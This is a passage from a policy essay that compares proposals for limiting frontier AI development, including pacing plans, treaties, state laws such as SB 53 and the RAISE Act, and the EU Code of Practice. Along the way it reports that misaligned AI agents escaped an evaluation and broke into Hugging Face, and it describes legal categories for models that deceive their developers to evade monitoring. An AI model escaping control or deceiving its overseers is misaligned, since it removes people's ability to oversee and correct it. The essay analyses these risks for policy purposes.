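The term "human capabilities" also needs a precise definition. People can do far more with an AI assistant than without one. If that counts as growth in human capability, each new model raises the limit for the next, as with the moving baselines discussed earlier. Measuring people without AI help, or at a fixed date, would prevent this.

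Leaving the last limit open has another cost, because it hides how much risk the whole series involves. Suppose each step up carries a 2% chance of permanently losing control, and the people who approve it consider that acceptable. After ten steps, the chance that it has happened is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Developers could divide a limit on total risk among the steps, as they could among models, but only if they knew roughly how many steps there would be.

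### A slower pace

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is mainly about speed, and he gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed him what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had already signed a letter under the name "pacing the frontier". Constantin sees it as one of the earlier calls behind OpenAI's proposal.

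Amodei proposes three steps to pace AI development, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time to pass, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

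He thinks developers could greatly reduce the danger by using an extra year or two to work on alignment. When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw no use for the time because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

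That argument also supports stopping. If researchers can learn almost endlessly from current models, they could learn a great deal before they needed a more capable one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for legislation. These include a speed limit on "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks no company should do this. He favours a rule requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

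Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Suppose, Häggström writes, that six more generations of models lead to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress ceases during each wait, the policy buys

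6 × 14 = 84 days.

The same calculation with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from legislators gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That is roughly the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference, so by his own reasoning Anthropic's voluntary wait is much too short. Even 12 to 18 months is optimistic, because the rule would restrict only one use of the new model, and researchers could still use the previous model to improve the new model's successor.

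A slower pace also doesn't determine where AI development ends up. Companies that take twice as long to reach a level of capability people can't control still reach it, unless something they learn on the way persuades them to stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

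An Observer contributor proposes a smaller slowdown. The article suggests letting AI development run at full speed while controlling releases, much as drug laboratories may develop dangerous compounds as long as regulators test them before they reach pharmacies. The comparison works best for harms caused by customers. It fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because the models involved escaped from OpenAI's own evaluation, so a rule about releases wouldn't have applied.

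### Agreement before superintelligence

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). They reject the idea of continuing development and deciding later. The prohibition wouldn't cover AI tools in general, which the institute thinks could help solve pressing problems.

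Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. This wide gap suggests that the public doesn't want an unrestricted race. It is weaker evidence about what sacrifices people would accept to prevent one, such as waiting years longer for a medical treatment.

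One signer argues in *the perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. On this view, public agreement is a matter of fairness as well as safety, so even a company that could prove its superintelligence was safe would have no right to build it on everyone's behalf.

In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz gives a practical reason to agree on an end state early. He writes that even if developers aligned a superintelligence with human wishes, nobody has a good plan for what to do next. People would face strong pressure to hand decisions over to it, and every known alternative would look worse in some way. If he is right, people have to choose an end state before they build a superintelligence, because choosing will be much harder afterwards. Altman and Brockman accept part of this argument in their warning about perfectly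 aligned AI, but they would let development continue while society decides.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes prohibiting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without the risks of human extinction, geopolitical instability and malicious use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). People would keep access to current, safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, they would need ways to check compliance.

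MIRI has also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its staff offer as an illustration because they are not experts in international law. They wrote it partly because members of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the agreement, which is more than fifty pages long. MIRI still held that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

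Treaty proposals of this kind predate the current models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It also drew on an earlier idea of holding back "godlike" AI until experts and policymakers were confident it could be developed safely.

### The proposals compared

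The proposals differ most in what would happen if the safety work failed.

| Proposal | End state | Condition for moving on | Who judges it | If the condition is never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Left open | A concrete milestone in monitoring AI | Developers, under a common standard | Developers stay below the limit, if they keep their promise |
| Altman and Brockman | People remain in control; society decides how far AI may exceed them | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitorability | Nobody named for each step; "society" for the final level | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence |
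| Amodei | No level named, but no full recursive self-improvement | Enough time to align and safeguard models | Developers and outside evaluators; an agency could lengthen waiting periods | Anthropic would stop if it lost its belief that AI can be built safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence unless it is safe, controllable and wanted | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | The prohibition stays |
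| MIRI treaty | No superintelligence until development can proceed without catastrophic risks | Removal of those risks | A coalition led by the US and China runs the halt | The halt continues |

All five proposals would keep AI below superintelligence if nobody learned to monitor more capable models and everyone kept their promises. But the first three require companies to recognise that monitoring hasn't caught up and to act against their own interests. The last two put the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead, as a safety case does.

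That burden can be too heavy. The statement doesn't define "broad" consensus, so a small group of scientists who thought superintelligence could never be controlled might block its development indefinitely. Amodei would count the lost benefits as a serious harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Keeping today's AI applications, as MIRI proposes, wouldn't help patients whose cures depended on more capable systems.

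Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and these two objections need separate answers. If a pause is infeasible because authoritarian states would continue, a treaty that really bound them would solve that problem. But no treaty would satisfy him if he thinks a pause is undesirable even when everyone takes part. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Until Amodei answers, it is hard to tell whether he disagrees with MIRI about politics or about AI.

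### Can anyone define the limits?

Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement could be enforced, because nobody has defined the term clearly enough. He asks whether the ban would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica says he is wary of new regulation and considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, but he regards short delays for safety testing as a reasonable compromise.

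Amodei agrees that self-improvement is a spectrum, and companies have used AI for mundane parts of the work for years. A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty because people can count days without agreeing on what self-improvement is. They still have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and which projects count as improving future models. Anthropic currently makes both judgements for its own 14-day rule.

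A ban on superintelligence is also hard to enforce directly because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so a company could break the ban by accident. To prevent that, regulators would have to stop training well below the forbidden level, using a measure they could check in advance.

MIRI proposes capping the scale of training, which is easier to inspect than intelligence but becomes less informative as methods improve. If developers learned to get twice as much from the same computing power every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research that makes training more efficient, and MIRI's proposal includes limits on research. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verifying compliance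 would be hard, especially distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work.

So both camps need a measurable substitute for what they fear, and all the substitutes are imperfect. If a cap on training is too strict, people lose benefits, but regulators can loosen it later. There may be no chance to recover if a perplexity limit misses a dangerous model.

### Stopping before anyone else does

A treaty needs government support, and the US and Chinese governments, whose support matters most, have shown little enthusiasm. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese government dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wants to slow down without letting it overtake the United States and supports restricting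 the chips it can buy. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit training.

People who want to stop therefore have to decide what a single company should do in the meantime. Some support "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy. Alexander wants to keep open a fallback he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

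In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls plan C racing under another name. He sees little practical difference between it and the openly nationalist argument that America should build the technology first. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up a dangerous technology because they expect someone worse to build it otherwise.

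In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that the leading AI companies should keep their lead. He says that monitoring and delays cost money, and that companies can afford them only if they are ahead. If the leaders stopped, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he promises that his views are independent.

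Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause to which Decker's objection hardly applies. One leading company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment research and products, and invite other companies to join. It would resume training if they didn't. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

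How much such a pause would hurt a company depends on how far ahead it is. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that openly available models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones in September. If the open models kept improving at the same speed, a three-month pause would leave the leading company about a month ahead of them, and a six-month pause would put it behind. Its lead over its closest commercial rivals may be much smaller, so they could overtake it sooner.

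Irving admits that deciding when to resume would be difficult. Suppose a company's rival announces that it has stopped large training runs but is continuing small experiments. The company has to decide whether this counts as joining the pause, and companies don't usually make big decisions on such ambiguous evidence. So he doubts that a conditional promise to pause is necessarily easier to get from a company than an actual pause.

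### Who benefits from a limit

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, was about to go public, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, whatever Amodei's motives.

Others make a similar point about competition from China. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls for pacing came at a "very suspicious" time, just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both also believe the companies' safety worries are genuine.

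A company can have selfish reasons for proposing a good rule, so it helps to look at how each rule would affect the company proposing it. A cap on capability that applied to everyone would hurt the leaders most, because they would reach it first and have to wait while their rivals caught up. A waiting period applied equally to every company would tend to keep companies in their current ranking, and it would favour American companies even more if combined with restrictions on Chinese chips. Von Thun's warning therefore applies more to Amodei's plan than to OpenAI's, at least until OpenAI chooses a number for the cap. A cap that its own models wouldn't reach for years would do it little harm.

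Both companies have taken steps that put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI paused its training in September and published perplexity scores that help competitors see where it stands. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in and delayed its next model. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The 14-day wait and the six-week delay came later and do affect those timelines.

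Anthropic hasn't published perplexity scores of its own. Mowshowitz suspects a legal reason, because the company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share sale and could face claims that it left the scores out of its prospectus. He wants Anthropic to release them after that date, or to explain why it considers perplexity a poor measure and name a better one.

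## Who sets the acceptable level: developers' and regulators' answers

Any limit on AI helps some companies and hurts others, so it matters who sets it. For now, developers mostly set their own limits. American legislators have defined the disasters they want to prevent, usually as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But neither they nor the European Union has decided how likely such a disaster can be before a model is unacceptable.

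### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society. A provider can help show that it complies by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Commitment 4 of the code's safety and security chapter sets out the rules on acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

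Under Commitment 4, a provider first writes its own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk it has identified, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to judge the risks, individually and together, and why a model that passes would be acceptably safe. It has to settle all this at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, then give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

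Next, the provider compares the model with the criteria. It must leave a safety margin because the model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed something, and people may get around the safeguards. It can continue developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model and, if necessary, restrict it, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

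The provider also sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case whose top claim the provider has written itself.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One accepts a model at its second hacking tier if a filter stops 99% of misuse attempts, and the other requires only 90%. The second company lets through ten times as many attempts, but no figure in Commitment 4 rules out its choice. The AI Office could still object, because the criteria must be "appropriate" and the provider must justify them. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model comes from the AI Act itself.

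The Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates can be in words rather than numbers. A provider may call a disaster "unlikely" without specifying whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI uses this freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers California's law. The framework defines three tiers of capability in each of three areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the top hacking tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

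These tiers describe what a model can do, so OpenAI still has to decide how much residual risk to accept at each one. It considers the scale and probability of harm, then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and leaves a margin for error. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model until it has added safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". But it doesn't publish that level, so the test is close to circular, with sufficient safeguards and acceptable risk each defined by the other. An outsider could use the framework to show that OpenAI had skipped a step, but would struggle to show that it had accepted too much risk.

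OpenAI also makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier. It reports that it has sometimes assumed a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is a cautious way to handle poor evidence, but it doesn't set how safe the model has to be afterwards.

The gap is widest for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. The European Code requires providers to define measurable tiers for this risk. OpenAI's framework has none for manipulation, because the company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The published document is a summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may go further.

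OpenAI's definition of severe harm also differs slightly from California's. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths as an example, while California also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 500 would be severe enough under California's law. It might also meet OpenAI's definition, since the company gives its figure only as an example.

### California, New York and Illinois

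California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Fraud that took $20,000 from each of 100,000 people would cost $2 billion but could fall outside the definition because it happened in many separate incidents.

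The figure of 50 was open to negotiation. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The legislature defined how much harm counts as catastrophic, but it left each large developer to set the thresholds for deciding whether a model might cause that much. The developer must publish those thresholds and its planned safeguards in a framework, follow the framework, and review it every year. It must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology will review each year which models and companies the law should cover, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider how much harm counts as catastrophic.

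SB 53 also sets a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The European Code does use other models as a baseline in its rules on protecting models from theft, which don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but it would be a poor general test of acceptable risk, for the reasons given earlier about moving baselines.

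New York's legislature originally wanted a stricter law. Its 2025 bill, the RAISE Act, would have prohibited developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill also came closer to stating a probability, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

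Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the requirement for a yearly outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

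The deleted ban also set no number and relied on the developer's own determination, but it would have given a court a reason to ask whether releasing the model was reasonable. Under the Californian approach, a court mostly has to ask whether the developer followed its own framework and described the risks honestly, and a developer with lax criteria could easily pass that test.

Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's.

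### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

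Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To suspend the model's development, release or internal use, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., because no other part of the government could order a suspension.

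An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, said the draft represents the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. But the reported version is narrower in some ways. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency might act if a developer's or evaluator's assessment found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, or if the developer hadn't completed the required reports. The framework also covered automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse, a category missing from the reported list of grounds for blocking a model.

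The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws unless federal laws were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. That condition is hard to reconcile with a power limited to imminent risks.

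Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill's threshold for government action is very high and leaves out harms such as fraud. This objection applies to the power to block a model, but the article goes too far in suggesting that the government couldn't regulate a model below the threshold. Developers would still have to test their frontier models, publish the results and admit evaluators. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

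| Text | Harm | Likelihood | When the developer must decide or report | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Systemic risks, some named in the Code | Provider estimates it; no stated maximum | Before further development, sale or use | Provider, by its own criteria; the Commission has separate powers under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Public report by the time of release | Developer |
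| New York's 2025 bill | 100 serious injuries or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | Before release | Developer, under a legal ban |
| New York's amended law | Catastrophic risk, as in California | No figure | Public report on release | Developer |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Periodic outside evaluation | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

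### Severity without probability

SB 53's limit of 50 deaths covers the severity of an accident but not its probability. For example, one model might have a 1 in 2 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another a 1 in a million chance each year of causing one that kills 60. The first would kill 20 people a year on average, and the second would kill one person about every 17,000 years. Only the second accident is large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. A court might decide that such a small chance isn't "material", but the law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material.

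Two developers could both comply with the law while one tolerates a hundred times as much risk as the other. This difference could matter a great deal for larger disasters. If an attack would kill a million people, a yearly probability of 1 in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while 1 in 10,000 means 100.

Legislators understandably leave the number out, because experts disagree about how to estimate it and few politicians want to tell voters how many deaths they consider tolerable. But Britain's nuclear regulator publishes figures for both the size of an accident and its yearly frequency, so the political difficulty can be overcome.

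"Imminent" doesn't supply the missing probability, because it is mostly about timing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per year of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and the danger is the same every week. The chance in any particular week is

1 − 0.9^(1/52) ≈ 0.2%.

A judge could reasonably find each week that no attack was imminent. If the model stayed on sale for five years, though, the chance of at least one attack would be

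1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The word fits a case in which AI agents are already breaking into hospital computers, but it describes a steady danger poorly. A model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon would probably pose a steady danger.

### Routine approval or an emergency power

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's June proposals differ sharply on who can block a model. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator can't block a release. The paper compares Anthropic's proposal to US government aircraft testing because officials could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

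Under routine approval, a company can't release a model until it satisfies a reviewer, whereas under an emergency power it can release the model unless the government proves that it is dangerous. If evaluators can't tell whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, the company can therefore release it under an emergency power but not under routine approval. Safety cases fit routine approval. Anthropic's draft requires testing before anyone can invoke the emergency power, but it puts the burden of stopping a model on the government.

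Routine approval has drawbacks. If a review takes three months and a company has a new model every two months, the company either falls further behind or asks for approval of several models at once. Reviewers would also be under pressure to approve models by default. Small changes would need an exemption, so somebody would have to decide which changes count as small.

Emergency powers can also be blunt. The US government used export controls to halt access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft bill would stop officials from suspending a model without a judge. The company has an obvious interest in that rule after losing access to its own products, but it is still reasonable to ask officials to show their evidence to somebody independent.

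Other proposals fall between the two approaches. A House discussion draft from June would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following their own safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A Massachusetts proposal would require independent evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

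The FRONTIER Act grew out of the House draft. The News International reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, so a stronger federal law is more likely than when Anthropic circulated its draft.

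### Training or release

A developer has the most evidence just before release, when it can test the finished model, so release is a natural point for a decision. But a decision then would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The company has also spent the money to train the model by then, which makes abandoning it much harder.

The European Code covers the period before release, because a provider has to stop development if it doesn't consider the risks acceptable. SB 53 has weaker requirements for this period. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. It also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns about the risks only when the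 model comes out.

The rules on reporting accidents leave another gap, because a developer could have an alarming near miss without having to report it under these rules. A Californian developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. If a model escapes but hurts nobody, the incident qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

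Waiting to review a model until it is finished also makes less sense when AI systems help build their successors, because an unreleased model can do much of that work. But training reviews have to rely on forecasts and results from earlier models, and a regulator who stopped every uncertain training run might block many models that would have been safe. A workable compromise would be to approve training up to a certain point and require another review before the developer continues.

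### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document at the White House. News reports called it both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the terms and signatories are the same.

Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards, and they accept that turning the steps into law may make sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'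 Safety Accord* notes that the document creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If the company wants a filter to stop half of all attempts to misuse a model, and the filter does, the auditor can report favourably. The four commitments wouldn't require anyone to ask whether half was enough. The accord could make companies more reliable at meeting their own standards, which would be useful, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

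The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility, arguing that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish them for breaking a public promise. It also supports letting companies choose auditors who have no government licence. But in June, Anthropic warned that companies might go "evaluator shopping" for the most generous assessment, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random. The Cato Institute does criticise the joint commitment for not specifying when the government may intervene or what it may do.

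Companies have since made more voluntary promises. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had agreed to ten principles for responsible development, following a meeting with King Charles III.

### Who ought to decide

The best argument for leaving the criteria to developers is that they understand the models. Singer and colleagues argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they wait. They propose letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to verify it. Companies can also act faster than legislators. New York's legislature introduced and passed a bill in 2025 that officials can't enforce until 2027, and several generations of models will have come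 out in between.

Some of the report's contributors have since joined the institutions it discusses. The report discloses that one writer now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but it shows how few people have the expertise the approach depends on. A government that wants to check a developer's work often has to hire from the same small group.

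Experts can also answer only part of the question. An engineer may know better than any voter that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but that knowledge doesn't give the engineer special authority to decide that strangers should accept the risk. People who might die in the disaster have a strong claim to a say, particularly if they never use the model and get none of the profits.

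There is an economic argument for public limits as well. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to make $20 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion.

But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so even if the courts made it pay everything it had, its own expected loss would be

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

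Releasing the model is worth $10 billion to the company after allowing for the risk. Society is worse off unless customers gain more than $30 billion on top of what they pay. An honest and well-informed company could still choose to release the model, so better testing wouldn't prevent this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Mother Jones, similarly doubts that companies will deal with the coming risks unless governments change their incentives.

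Public consent is hard to get, though. Nobody can ask everyone on Earth, so legislatures have to decide for them, but California's legislature can't represent people in Kenya or Japan. Legislators may also give too little weight to patients and others who would benefit from a model but don't yet know it.

A government official who could stop any model might also abuse that power to punish a company for its politics or help a competitor. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, as CNA reports. In its June framework, the company proposed protections including quick appeals, equal treatment for equally capable models, and a rule that the agency go to court instead of imposing penalties itself.

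Another proposal was "cabined discretion", which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on certain violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger. This would make it hard for officials to invent a reason to block a model, but it would leave them dependent on private evaluators. If an intelligence agency learned that terrorists were using a model to build a weapon, and the evaluators had missed the danger, the agency in charge of AI might have no grounds to act. A safer arrangement would let the agency use its own evidence, subject to quick court review. Anthropic suggests something similar for imminent dangers, with temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them within a set period.

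The arguments for expertise, consent and limits on officials are easier to reconcile if different people do different jobs. After a public debate about the benefits, a legislature could set a limit on the probability of disasters above a severity it chooses. Developers would then argue that their models meet that limit, independent reviewers would check the argument, and courts would stop officials from changing the limit to suit a particular company. British nuclear regulation already divides the work in roughly this way. A similar AI law would need risk estimates good enough to compare with the legislature's limit.

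## Whether risk can be estimated well enough to test against a limit

A legislature could limit a model's risk by law to no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, but to apply that limit, someone would have to estimate the risk accurately enough to tell whether the model exceeds it.

### What testing alone can show

The most direct method is to run a system many times and count the failures. As the earlier example of monitored sessions showed, it takes about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The figure comes from the chance of n independent trials in a row without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the system fails with probability p on each. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% when

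n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. So does asking for 99% confidence, more or less, even if nothing fails.

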